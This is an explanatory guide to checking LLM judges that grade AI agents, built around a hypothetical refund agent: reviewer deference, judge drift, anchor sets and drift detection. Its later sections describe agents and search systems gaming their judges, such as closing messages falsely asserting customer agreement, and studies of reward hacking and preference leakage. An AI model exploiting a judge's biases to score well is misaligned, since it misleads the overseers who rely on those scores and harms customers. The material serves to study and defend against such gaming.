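People who judged first did far better until they saw the wrong assessment. Then most of their advantage disappeared, and the remaining difference between the groups could have been chance. Asking people to grade first therefore helps only if the team keeps that first grade. If it instead stores a grade they revised after seeing the judge's verdict, it may lose most of the benefit.

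A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, supports this. In the three cases where the system was wrong and the statements pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the system's assessment put the probability of guilt at 18 out of 100, compared with 28 for those who saw the assessment first. With the assessment on screen, about 30% of each group got all three cases right.

In this study's first experiment, only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong assessment, while 58 gave the right answer and the other 67 chose "medium". So the wrong assessment mostly made people unsure of a case that many of them could have judged correctly on their own. This is still a serious problem for a team that needs a clear pass or fail. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* overstates the result when it cites the study as evidence that people usually agree blindly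 with a machine's assessment if they see it before making their own.

Participants in an experiment may also be more critical than staff with a queue of cases. Agudo and colleagues mention a system that predicts whether prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials go against its assessment only 3.2% of the time, although fewer than one in five of the prisoners it rates as high-risk go on to reoffend. The experiments don't explain why participants and officials differ.

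*Putting a human in the loop* found no sign that reviewers were better at catching large errors, in an experiment where people could adjust an algorithm's predictions of how well others had performed. They adjusted 64% of the predictions with smaller errors and 60% of those with large ones, and made smaller changes when the error was large.

### What deference does to the judge's score

The damage is greater when people's corrected verdicts become the standard for checking the judge. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured this in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). Their 410 annotators read excerpts from community conversations, mostly about COVID-19 vaccination, and chose which themes applied. Some worked alone, and others saw themes suggested by a model. Five people labeled each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three chose it.

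When people worked alone on the vaccination excerpts, their majority choices overlapped with GPT-4's suggestions only 40% of the time. When they saw the suggestions, the overlap was between 81% and 87%, whether or not they were told that the suggestions came from AI.

Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of human labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of the right themes a model finds with the share of its choices that are right. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, though its own labels were the same in both cases. Collecting five human votes per excerpt didn't keep the standard independent of the model, because all five people had seen the same suggestions.

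Some of the changes may have been improvements. The task was subjective, and people who worked alone often disagreed with one another. Specialists might also defer less than these crowd workers did. But the experiment leaves little doubt that checking a judge against grades made with its help can make the judge look much more accurate than it is.

For example, the refund judge passed 24 of the 60 runs that independent graders failed, a false pass rate of 40%. Suppose reviewers instead saw the judge's verdicts and corrected only 12 of those 24. The records would then show 48 failed runs, of which the judge passed 12, so its false pass rate would appear to be 25%. The rate would be lower only because the other 12 bad runs were counted as good.

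Dietz and colleagues call this the rubber-stamp effect, and say it tends to get worse as reviewers tire and the task becomes repetitive. Dietz adds time pressure as a cause. Many tools then feed the reviewers' corrections back to the judge, for example by putting them into its prompt as model answers. If a reviewer has let "whatever" pass as agreement to a refund, the judge now has a human-approved example of the mistake the review should have caught. It will probably make that mistake more often, and the next reviewer will see another confident "pass". The bias that *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns about has then entered the human feedback that was supposed to remove it.

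### Remedies and what they cost

**People grade first.** The reviewer sees the transcript and the rubric, and the software shows the judge's verdict only after storing her grade. If the two differ, another person can decide, as Agudo and colleagues suggest, but the first grade stays in the record. Reviewers then get no help from the judge with long transcripts, though showing them evidence without a verdict, such as the relevant database record or a list of tool calls, can reduce the burden. Withholding the verdict may also slow reviewers less than expected. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, people took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt alone and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's suggestions, though part of the difference came from an extra question about whether the suggestions were helpful.

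**Planted errors test the reviewers.** In some reviews the reviewer has to see the judge's verdict, for instance when a clerk decides whether to reverse a refund that the judge failed. Dietz and colleagues propose planting wrong labels in such work and rewarding people who find them. Ten planted cases a month would take the shop 100 minutes. If the clerk misses four, something is clearly wrong, but ten cases are too few to estimate her miss rate precisely. The shop also has to write errors as subtle as the judge's real ones, exclude them from every estimate, and tell staff about the tests in advance, or it will lose their trust. Dietz and colleagues borrowed the idea from security work and didn't test it on people who grade AI output.

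If 200 reviews no longer fit into the month, the shop should review fewer runs rather than spend less time on each. Going from 120 random runs to 60 widens the margin of error from 8 points to about 12, which the shop can calculate and report. If reviewers hurry instead, the calculated margin stays at 8 points but doesn't account for the unknown number of verdicts they get wrong.

**Overrule rates can reveal deference to the judge**, but only with something to compare them to. According to *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems*, few corrections may mean either an accurate model or careless review. In the shop's locked set, independent graders passed 7 of the 43 runs that the judge failed, or 16%. If the clerk overrules only 4% of the judge's fails on a similar mix of runs, she is probably deferring.

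A high overrule rate can be a problem too, because the human reviewers may be wrong. The same article cites a study of hospital records in which people were wrong in nearly half of the cases where they disagreed with the AI. The shop should therefore have someone settle a sample of the disagreements without knowing which verdict came from the automated judge.

Telling reviewers that the judge makes mistakes takes much less effort than any of these measures. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that such a warning reduced how much non-experts adopted an AI system's bias in a simulated medical task. Merely labeling a suggestion as AI-made had little effect in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues. A warning is worth giving, but there is no reason to think it can replace independent grading.

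### What to record about the judge

Six months later, the shop may want to know why its judge passed a certain kind of refund. Often it can't find out, because somebody changed the prompt without recording why. *LLJ Cards*, the September 2026 proposal by Chehbouni and colleagues, aims to prevent this with 45 questions on five cards. The cards cover the context, the criteria, trials of the judge, its final set-up and the checks on its results.

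Its most useful questions are about decisions that the final score doesn't show. Which models and prompts did the team try before it chose this one, and how did they do? Why did it stop looking? Did it change the criteria after seeing the judge's results? A team that tried 30 prompts and reports only the best one may have been lucky, and the reader can't tell unless the other 29 are on record. The cards also cover what harm a wrong result could cause and how the team plans to maintain or retire the judge.

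For the trial stage, Chehbouni and colleagues recommend a mixture of random and difficult cases, which the shop's monthly reviews can supply. They drew the questions from a review of existing research, and didn't test whether teams that answer them end up with better judges. They also had summaries, safety training and data labeling in mind. An agent's judge needs some further entries, above all on what evidence it sees and how people review its work. One month's record for the refund judge might look like this:

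| Entry | Example | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Estimates the monthly pass rate and picks runs for review. Must not approve refunds. | Cards |
| Set-up | Exact model version, date of access, settings, full prompt, rubric version 4 | Cards |
| Trials | Two models and six prompts, with all results. Stopped when three changes in a row brought no improvement. | Cards |
| Changes to the criteria | "Whatever" no longer counts as agreement. The returns specialist decided this after reading 12 disputed runs. | Cards |
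| Harm if wrong | Customers get the wrong amount, or the shop releases a worse agent. | Cards |
| Evidence | Messages and tool calls in order, and the refund record from the database | Added for agents |
| Human grades | 120 random runs, 60 doubtful ones and 20 complaints, stored separately | Added for agents |
| What reviewers saw | No verdict from the judge until they had saved their own | Added for agents |
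| Checks on reviewers | Found 8 of 10 planted errors, spent ten minutes on a typical run, overruled 14% of the judge's fails | Added for agents |
| Next check | Re-score a fixed set of runs next month, or sooner if the model, agent or returns policy changes | Cards, made specific |

The shop should add a new record each month without changing the old ones. If the clerk's overrule rate falls from 14% to 4% over half a year, for example, the shop can see the drop only by comparing the records.

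## Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

Suppose the refund judge passed 80% of the agent's runs last month and 85.5% this month. The agent may have improved, but four other things can also change the score.

| What changed | Example | How the shop could find out |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | A new version asks for the customer's agreement more reliably | Give the old and new versions the same test requests, and have people grade both |
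| The incoming tasks | More customers return damaged goods | Compare the pass rates for each kind of refund |
| The judge | The provider replaces the model behind it | Have the judge re-score old runs |
| The rubric | Somebody rewords the line on clear explanations | Have the judge re-score old runs with both wordings |
| The people | Graders have grown used to an agent that pays before asking | Have them regrade old runs without seeing their first grades |

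A change in the mix of tasks can have a large effect on the pass rate by itself. If the agent handles 80% of ordinary returns properly but only 50% of damaged goods, its pass rate falls from 77% to 71% when damaged goods grow from 10% to 30% of returns.

The software that reads a judge's verdicts is part of the judge. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, let pairs of judges debate which of two answers was better, and accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points. But their software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and kept no record of how often this happened, so they couldn't tell how much of the gain came from the debate. The shop would have a similar problem if a new judge model wrote "Passed", the shop's software accepted only "PASS", and nobody had kept the raw output.

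### The same agent with a new judge

In this case, the only change is a new version of the judge's model. It still passes 133 of the 140 locked runs that people passed, but it also passes 36 of the 60 that people failed, up from 24. Take the earlier estimate that people would pass 72.7% of the agent's runs as the truth. The judge's score then rises although the agent's work is the same:

old judge: 0.727 × 95% + 0.273 × 40% = 80%

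new judge: 0.727 × 95% + 0.273 × 60% = 85.5%

The shop's correction makes this worse, because it still uses the old judge's false pass rate. The error-rate correction now gives (0.855 − 0.40) / 0.55, or about 83% good runs, when the truth is still about 73%. Prediction-powered inference, which subtracts the old gap of 8.5 points, gives 77%. If the shop had planned to let the agent handle larger refunds once people would pass 80% of its runs, it might now do so because the judge was updated.

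### Re-scoring a fixed set of runs

An anchor set is a fixed set of runs with fixed human grades that the current judge re-scores at intervals. The shop can use its 200 locked runs. A new agent or a different mix of customers can't change these runs, so if the rubric and the stored evidence also stay the same, any change in the result comes from the judge. Here the judge passes 169 of the 200 instead of 157.

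Re-scoring also gives the shop the new judge's error rates. With these, the correction produces the right answer again, (0.855 − 0.60) / (0.95 − 0.60), or about 73%. But the new judge is worse at telling good runs from bad, so the margin of error grows from about 8 points to about 13. The shop would do better to keep the old judge if it still can.

Evaluators should compare the two judges run by run. If one judge passed 157 of 200 runs and the other passed 169 of a separate 200, the difference could easily be due to chance. But suppose both judged the same 200 runs, and 12 verdicts changed from fail to pass while none changed the other way. If verdicts varied at random, they would be equally likely to switch in either direction, and all 12 would switch the same way only about 1 time in 2,000. Yang and colleagues used this kind of paired test to compare successive models. They found no reliable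 change in accuracy between neighboring releases of the MiniMax model from M2 to M2.7, so a new version number doesn't always mean a different judge.

The evidence has to be frozen too. In *EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a judge checks agents' claims against the live web pages they cite. The same agent runs scored 69.0% at first, 63.0% when judged 20 days later and 61.4% after 30 days, because prices, availability and other details on the pages had changed. This is intentional, since a recommendation based on an old price is less useful. But if anchors were judged this way, the judge would seem to have become stricter. The shop should therefore store the database record with each anchor, so that the judge doesn't look up an order that somebody has since edited.

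### How a judge changes without notice

Developers often call a model by a general name that the provider can point to a newer version. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. The name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. All nine providers offered dated or numbered versions, but only five documented a name that developers could use to keep calling one fixed model.

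A pinned name is still the best protection available, but it doesn't guarantee identical behavior, because the provider may change a content filter, a hidden instruction or the numerical precision at which it runs the model. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that let outsiders verify that the model they were using was the one described in its published safety evaluation. Providers also retire old versions, so the shop will eventually have to change its judge.

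*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for unannounced changes by sending the same short requests to 189 hosted models every hour for more than four months and comparing the probabilities they gave to the next word fragment. It found 37 suspected changes, in 29 of the models. All but three of the changes involved models with downloadable weights, which users might expect to be the most stable. Most models showed no change, but the risk is too high for a judge the shop plans to use for years.

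### New judges are not always stricter

Developers often assume that newer models grade more harshly. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with proposals for machine-learning research and three pairs of successive models:

- Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5.
- Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones.
- Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments were still specific to each one.

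After the Mistral update, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed. This overstates the update's effect, because scoring the proposals twice with the same version changed about 45%. The loss of nearly all distinctions between proposals is more serious, and no correction can restore them.

Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge with about 200 calls on a small anchor set before using it, and asking these questions in order:

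| Question | If the answer is yes |
|---|---|
| Has the judge stopped separating good work from bad? | Don't use it |
| Has it changed the order of the items by more than scoring them twice with one version would? | Re-score the old work with the new judge, or keep the old judge |
| Have the scores only shifted up or down? | Calculate a new correction |

They set their thresholds before trying the check on the change from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The check indicated a shift toward strictness, which a larger set of proposals confirmed. But the 48 anchors underestimated the shift, at 0.45 standard deviations compared with 0.73 on the larger set. With Gemma, the anchors overestimated it, at 0.30 compared with 0.11. Half of the anchors were chosen because they were clearly sound or clearly flawed, which helps to reveal a broken judge but gives a poor estimate of its average change. Random anchors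 are better for updating a correction.

### Why repeated tests raise false alarms

A team that knows when its judge changed can re-score the anchors once and use an ordinary statistical test. To catch unannounced changes, a team has to keep testing, and each test adds another chance of a false alarm. A test at the usual 5% level raises a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed. With twelve independent monthly tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%.

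Many dashboards test a moving window of recent scores each time a new score arrives. Neighboring windows share most of their data, so the risk of a false alarm grows more slowly with each test than it would if the tests were independent. But there may be hundreds of tests, and the team investigates as soon as one raises an alarm, so an unlucky run of scores at any point is enough to start a needless investigation.

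For monthly checks, the shop can require stronger evidence by testing at the 0.4% level. This keeps the chance of a false alarm over the year below 5%, and the 12 one-way switches would still count as a change. Continuous monitoring needs a method that stays valid however often the shop checks the results.

### The method in *Who Drifted*

Yitao Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, combines such a method with an anchor set to decide whether a falling score comes from the product or the judge:

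1. A cheap judge scores every answer, and a stronger judge scores a random 30% of them. Software combines their scores to check whether quality has fallen on any criterion in any topic.
2. After every fifth answer, the strong judge also re-scores one anchor, drawn at random from a set of 200. The software records the gap between the judge's score and the human one.
3. The software makes an imaginary bet that the average gap has changed, and raises an alarm about the judge if it wins enough.
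4. A rule compares the times of the two alarms and returns "none", "system" or "judge".

The third step is easiest to follow with the refund judge. Suppose the software starts with one dollar and bets that the judge has become more lenient. Each time the judge re-scores an anchor, the software multiplies its money by one of three numbers:

| Result for the anchor | Money multiplied by | Old judge | New judge |
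|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes a run that people failed | 1.23 | 12% of anchors | 18% |
| Judge and people agree | 0.98 | 84.5% | 78.5% |
| Judge fails a run that people passed | 0.73 | 3.5% | 3.5% |

With the old judge, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. With the new judge, it is about 1.015, and the money tends to grow. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that a player who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The software can therefore check its winnings after every anchor without raising the risk of a false alarm.

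For chat answers, Yitao Li runs ten bets, one on leniency and one on strictness for each of five criteria. An alarm requires at least one bet to reach $100, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. The software sets each stake from earlier results, so nobody has to know the size of the change in advance.

The last step needs this rule because a harsher judge also makes the product look worse. The quality alarm may then sound first, since the strong judge scores more new answers than anchors. The rule is therefore to wait for a set number of further answers, called the guard window. The result is "judge" if the anchor alarm sounds before the window ends, and "system" otherwise.

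### Results on chat answers and summaries

Yitao Li built streams of 1,200 items from about 1,500 chat answers and 1,500 summaries, all with human ratings, and made a change after item 300. In one test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro as the strong judge. In another, the model stayed the same but received a stricter prompt. Each test used 60 streams, and the guard window for the stricter prompt was 300 items.

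| What changed | Result counted | Chat answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge's model | "Judge" | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| The judge's prompt | "Judge" | 57 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| The prompt, and the answers got worse | "Judge" | 53 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Only the answers got worse | "System" | 41 of 60 | 56 of 60 |
| Nothing | Any alarm (false) | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The usual rolling test, applied to the same anchor scores, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged chat streams and 67% of the unchanged summary streams. The new method is clearly better at avoiding them.

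With the stricter prompt, the rule returned "judge" in 110 of 120 chat streams, but in half of those 120 the answers had also become worse. It returns "judge" in such cases by design, because a changed judge can't be trusted to measure the product. A team that gets this result therefore has to update its correction and then check the product again. The 60 out of 60 result came from an easier test of blame than it appears. The new model was more lenient, and the quality monitor detects only falling scores, so the change was very unlikely to be attributed to the product.

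The anchors also have to be re-scored often enough to keep up with the quality monitor. When Yitao Li used 50 anchors and re-scored one after every 20 answers, the method attributed an artificial change in the judge to the product in 48 of 60 chat streams. A longer guard window reduces this error without raising the risk of wrongly attributing a change to the judge, but the team waits longer to learn that the product is at fault. With the stricter prompt, extending the window from 50 to 300 items cut the number of streams in which the change was attributed to the product from 29 to 10 of 120.

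None of these data came from agents. Each item was a single piece of text, with no tool calls or database to check. The 60 streams also reuse the same items and judge scores, so the experiment covers one change of model and one change of prompt, each on two kinds of text.

For the shop, re-scoring all 200 anchors at once may be more practical. By a rough calculation, the bet on the refund judge would need about 300 re-scored anchors to reach $20, because it compares each verdict with an average gap. Comparing each new verdict with the old judge's verdict on the same anchor needs only the 200. Re-scoring them would cost $164 at 82 cents a run, which is what the best judge for desktop agents cost. The continuous method suits a product with so many runs that a month's delay would be expensive.

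### Small edits to the rubric

The shop's own staff can also change the judge by editing its rubric. *When Rubrics Backfire* (ICLR 2026) describes edits that look like harmless refinements and leave scores steady on the benchmarks used for validation, but shift the judge's preferences on the kind of work it will actually grade. Accuracy on that work fell by up to 27.9%. That is the worst case, so it doesn't indicate how much damage a typical edit does.

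Suppose the shop changes "the agent explained the refund clearly" to "the agent explained the refund clearly and completely", and tests the new wording on 50 ordinary returns. The judge's verdicts stay the same because these explanations are short and easy to make complete. But on refunds for damaged goods, the judge may start failing agents that correctly leave out the details of the supplier's warranty. An average over all refunds could hide this change if damaged goods are rare.

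The shop should therefore treat a reworded rubric like a new model, and have the judge re-score the anchors with both versions. It should look at each kind of refund separately and read the runs on which the verdict changed. If the judge's verdicts also help to train an agent, the shift can change the agent's behavior, so the shop should do this check before any training.

### When the people change

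People revise their criteria when they first grade, and they may keep revising them for months. *The Annotator Calibration Gap*, a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes how this can happen. Each rater settles borderline cases by a private rule, or a senior colleague answers a question in the team chat and only those present learn the answer. A new rater who follows the written rubric then appears to be the one making mistakes. The post gives no data on how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible.

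A change in the human graders can make a steady judge look unreliable. If the shop's graders gradually start to allow payment before agreement, the judge will disagree with them more often, and the shop may retune it to match their mistake. Re-scoring the anchors would show that the judge hasn't changed, but it wouldn't reveal the change in the graders.

To find out, people have to regrade some anchors without seeing the earlier grades. *LLMEval* (2023) used a simple version, in which about 2% of the tasks given to human raters were repeats. tianpan.co recommends a monthly set of 20 to 50 cases that raters know to be a test, to train them rather than catch their mistakes. Hidden repeats measure ordinary work better, because people take more care when they know somebody is checking. Varying the repeated runs can help keep graders from remembering their old verdicts.

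Suppose the shop's graders originally passed 28 of 40 anchors and now pass 33. The returns specialist should read the runs whose grades changed. If the graders have become careless, they need a reminder and the old grades stand. If the shop now prefers the way they are grading, its standard has changed and it should write the new one into the rubric.

### What frozen anchors miss

Anchors can show that a judge still grades old runs as it used to, but not that it grades new ones correctly. If a new agent's more convincing messages raise the judge's false pass rate, the old correction gives the shop wrong results, just as it does after a change of judge, but the anchor scores stay the same.

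*Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Jiapeng Li, 2026) measured this problem on real agent work. Three unchanging judges assessed patches that 35 versions of a coding agent wrote for 250 problems from SWE-bench Verified, with the benchmark's tests as the standard. The judges passed more of the patches that failed the tests when more capable agents had written them. In 20 comparisons between an older and a newer version, the judges' raw scores misstated the difference by an average of 3.8 percentage points. Correcting the newer version's score with error rates from the older one increased the average error to 19.5 points.

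The correction does so much harm because, as with the refund judge, it magnifies any change in the judge's errors. The coding judges saw only the problem and the patch, and some of them separated good patches from bad so poorly that the correction was very unstable. It would have done less harm with a better judge. Faulty tests may also explain part of the trend, since a larger share of a strong agent's "failed" patches may be good, but people have not yet reviewed those patches. Even so, the shop shouldn't apply an old correction to a new version of its agent without checking it on some of that version's runs. Dietz and colleagues make a similar point about search systems, noting that researchers usually test a judge on past systems but need it to recognize the best future ones.

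New kinds of task cause the same difficulty. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026), in *PromptOps*, call it "judge drift" when a fixed judge agrees less with people because the incoming work has changed. They repeatedly retuned judges on conversations from online shops and abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-scoring conversations partway through. In one set-up, the retuned judge's error was 58% lower than an untuned judge's before the change, 12% higher just after it, and 25% lower by the end. The judge had probably been fitted too closely to the earlier conversations. Its recovery depended on immediate and correct human scores for every conversation, which a real shop won't have.

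If the refund agent starts offering store credit, an anchor set with no store credit cases can't show how well the judge handles them. There may also be too few anchors to detect a change in one kind of refund. Yitao Li acknowledges this limit, which arises because the method pools anchors from all topics.

An anchor's human grade can also become wrong when the policy changes. Suppose the shop raises the limit for refunds without approval from $100 to $150. An old run with an unapproved $120 refund has the grade "fail", but a judge that follows the new policy should pass it. The anchor comparison would then count a correct verdict as an error and might raise a false alarm about the judge. Yitao Li recommends relabeling the anchors periodically for this reason.

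### Fixing versions and marking breaks

The shop should pin the judge to a dated model version, and add the policy text and the verdict-reading software to its monthly record of the judge's set-up. It should re-score the anchors every month and before any planned change to that set-up. Where possible, it should change only one part at a time. If it updates the agent and the judge on the same day, it can still have the old judge score some of the new runs, unless the provider has withdrawn the old judge's model.

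If the anchor scores are steady but the judge's errors on the random runs that people grade each month have changed, the likely cause is a change in the agent, the tasks or the people grading. The shop can tell these apart with the checks in the first table.

A few times a year, the people who set the standard should regrade part of the anchor set. The shop should keep the old grades and record a date and a reason for the new ones. If a new grade corrects a plain mistake, the shop can apply the correction to past months too. If the standard itself has changed, the shop should start a new rubric version and compare pass rates across the change only if it regrades runs from both periods under the same rules. When a new kind of task appears, the shop should add a dated block of anchors and keep the old block intact so that it can still compare judges on the same runs.

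When the judge has to change, both versions should score the same month's runs. The shop can then mark the break in its records:

| Month | Judge | Raw score | Error rates used | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Old | 80% | Old judge's | 73% |
| 2 | Old | 80% | Old judge's | 73% |
| 2 | New | 85.5% | New judge's | 73% |
| 3 | New | 88% | New judge's, confirmed on fresh runs | 80% |

The dashboard should start a new line for the new judge's raw scores, because joining them to the old ones would show a false improvement in month 2. In month 3, the agent improved by about seven points, but the new judge's raw score rose by only 2.5. The corrected scores can share a line if the rubric and standard are the same, as long as the chart shows their margins of error and marks the month in which the judge changed.

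## Guarding against agents fitted to the judge

An unchanged judge can stop representing people if the shop keeps using it to decide which version of the agent to keep. Suppose a developer tries two new prompts. The first makes the agent more careful, so people would pass 75% of its runs. The second leaves the share of good runs at 70%, but the agent now ends every conversation with "As you agreed, I have sent your refund." The judge often takes this as evidence that the customer agreed, so it passes 70% of the bad runs instead of 40%:

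careful agent: 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 40% = 81%

reassuring agent: 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 70% = 87.5%

The developer keeps the reassuring agent, though people would prefer the careful one. She hasn't cheated, and she may not know why the reassuring agent scores higher. Re-scoring the anchor set wouldn't reveal the problem.

The same thing can happen when she edits one prompt until the score rises, or when software trains the agent on the judge's scores and tries far more variations than she could. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as a sum:

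judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Noise in a judge's scores mostly averages out over many runs, but bias doesn't. For example, if a judge gives higher scores to long or confident answers, an agent can raise its score by writing them. Evaluation is circular when the same judge, or a closely related model, helped build the system being scored. The score then includes whatever bias the system has learned to exploit.

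### The UMBRELA debate

The clearest experiment on circularity concerns search systems, not agents. TREC is a long-running evaluation of search technology supported by NIST. In one of its 2024 tasks, each system returned a ranked list of 100 text passages for each of 301 queries. People traditionally grade such passages for relevance. UMBRELA, an open-source tool modeled on a method from Microsoft's Bing, uses a language model instead.

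Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, argued that UMBRELA could replace the people. They ranked the systems once by its grades and once by human grades, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = 1 − 2 × share of pairs of systems that the rankings put in opposite order

Tau was 0.89, so the rankings disagreed on only about 5.5% of pairs. The queries were new, so the model couldn't have learned the answers in training. Upadhyay and colleagues also tried having people revise UMBRELA's grades, or grade only passages it had selected. Neither brought the ranking closer to the fully human one, so the extra human work didn't seem to help. On single queries, the rankings agreed much less, with an average tau of 0.55.

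Clarke and Dietz (2024) replied in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Both had worked on the 2023 paper by Faggioli and colleagues, which found a tau of 0.86 with an older model but still advised against giving up human grades. Their first objection is that weak systems are easy to tell apart, which raises the overall correlation. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so UMBRELA and the people disagreed on the order of about one pair in four. Researchers who want to show that a new system beats the best existing ones need the top of the ranking to be correct.

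The second objection is that a team can build a system to score well with the judge. The team WaterlooClarke did this openly. It collected the top 20 documents from each of 15 preliminary rankings and had GPT-4o grade them and then compare the best ones in pairs. The resulting system ranked 5th by UMBRELA's grades and 28th by human grades. The team used the grading prompt from the 2023 paper instead of UMBRELA's, so keeping UMBRELA's prompt secret would not have stopped it.

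Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team using the judge. They re-sorted each system's list by UMBRELA's grades and scored the new lists twice, once with those same grades and once with human grades.

| Systems compared | Tau with people, as submitted | Tau with people, after re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 of 75 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | Not reported | 0.38 |
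| Top 5 | Not reported | −0.40 |

After re-sorting, twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's grades but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human grades, on a scale where 1 means that the most relevant passages always come first. The task would have looked nearly solved from the automatic scores alone.

The figure for the top five is the most striking in the table but the least reliable. With only five systems, two unrelated rankings would give a tau of −0.40 or lower about a quarter of the time. People had graded only 27 of the queries, and neither side published margins of error. After re-sorting, the leading systems' human scores were so close that chance could easily have changed their order. Among the top 20, tau fell only from 0.51 to 0.44, so UMBRELA already ranked the best systems poorly before anyone built it into them. The inflated scores and the fall in tau from 0.84 to 0.63 across 60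 systems are better evidence that circularity does harm.

Re-sorting by UMBRELA's grades also consistently improved the systems by human standards. In a separate submission, WaterlooClarke used a language model to re-sort the organizers' baseline list, which moved it from 9th to 4th place in the human ranking. So developers have a good reason to put a judge inside their systems. The refund agent might do better work if it checked each draft against the rubric before acting, but the shop would then need a different way to measure the improvement.

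### Later evidence from search

Clarke and Dietz argue that grading passages and ranking them are the same task, since both predict how relevant a passage is. Ian Soboroff of NIST, who co-wrote the case for replacing people, has made the same point. *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) supports it with an experiment in which models built for ranking served as judges and outperformed UMBRELA in about 40 to 50% of cases.

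Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) of Google DeepMind report in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* that automated judges clearly favored systems that rank with language models and had trouble detecting small but real differences between systems. A preliminary test found no evidence that the judges were biased against AI-written text. In *LLMs as Assessors*, Saha, Mitra and Dutta (2026) had models highlight the relevant parts of Wikipedia articles that people had already marked. The models did badly when only a short passage in a long article mattered. Saha and colleagues conclude that models can save human assessors a lot of work but can't replace them.

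The TREC organizers kept human assessors the following year, as Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. The queries were longer, and assessors graded each passage by how many parts of the query it answered. Agreement between the best automated grades and the human ones was only 0.30 to 0.34, where 1 is perfect. The 0.89 from 2024 compared rankings of systems, not grades of passages, so these lower figures don't refute it. However, several of the researchers who had proposed replacing human assessors were still using them.

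Other researchers still propose one model for both roles. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, Fernandes and Pereira (2026) tested the model Jev both as a judge and as a tool for re-sorting search results. As a judge, it ranked systems much as experts' grades did, with a tau of 0.90 to 0.93. Re-sorting results with Jev raised the search score from 0.333 to 0.633 on a collection with reference grades from a language model, and from 0.356 to 0.403 on one graded by experts. The collections also differ in document length and in how many results Jev re-sorted, so it's impossible to tell from these figures how much of the larger gain people would notice. Jev didn't grade its own results in either test, but a team that used it for both jobs would repeat the mistake in the UMBRELA simulation.

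Even a human-written answer key offers limited protection. In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) built a report-writing system, Crucible, to exploit a judge that looks for a list of facts and checks whether the cited sources support each sentence. People had written the facts for 19 report requests without help from a language model. When Crucible had both the facts and the judge's prompts, it scored 0.97 to 0.99 on every measure. No real developer would have the exact list, but Crucible sometimes guessed a fact on it without help. For the refund agent's confirmation message, almost any model could guess that the list includes the amount and the card.

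The same study reports early results from TREC 2025. In a track with automatic grading, checking citations with the judge's own prompt raised the citation support score from 0.83 to 0.99, and the variants that used the check all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In another track, human graders gave the team's methods citation support scores ranging from 0.59 to 0.80. The tracks had different tasks, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but a judge that gives every method nearly full marks can't help a developer choose between them.

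### Judges and related models

A judge can favor a system that shares its origin, even if that system never used the judge. Dietz and colleagues call one form of this "LLM narcissism", in which a judge tends to give high scores to text that resembles its own. For example, GPT-4 may favor answers from systems built on GPT-4 even when people see no difference in quality.

This preference isn't universal. The GPT-4o judge in Lù and colleagues' study overestimated the Qwen agent more than the GPT-4o agent, so a team should check for favoritism rather than assume it.

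The relationship can also pass through training data. Developers often train a small model on answers written by a larger one, and the small model picks up the larger one's habits. If the larger model then serves as the judge, it may reward those habits. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Preference Leakage* and measured it as follows:

1. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answered the same 30,000 requests.
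2. The researchers trained separate copies of a small model on each set of answers. These copies are the "students".
3. Two students answered new questions, and the two models that had taught them each chose the better answers.
4. The researchers calculated how far each judge's win rate for its own student exceeded the average of the two judges' win rates for that student.

For instance, if GPT-4o gives its student 62% of the wins and Gemini gives the same student 38%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's figure is 24% above it. The table shows the average excess when the students of GPT-4o and Gemini are both versions of one small model, Mistral 7B.

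| Relationship between the judge and the model that wrote the training answers | Average excess |
|---|---|
| They are the same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself learned from the judge's answers | 19.3 to 22.3% |
| They belong to the same series, such as GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo | 8.9% |
| They come from the same company but different series | 2.8% |

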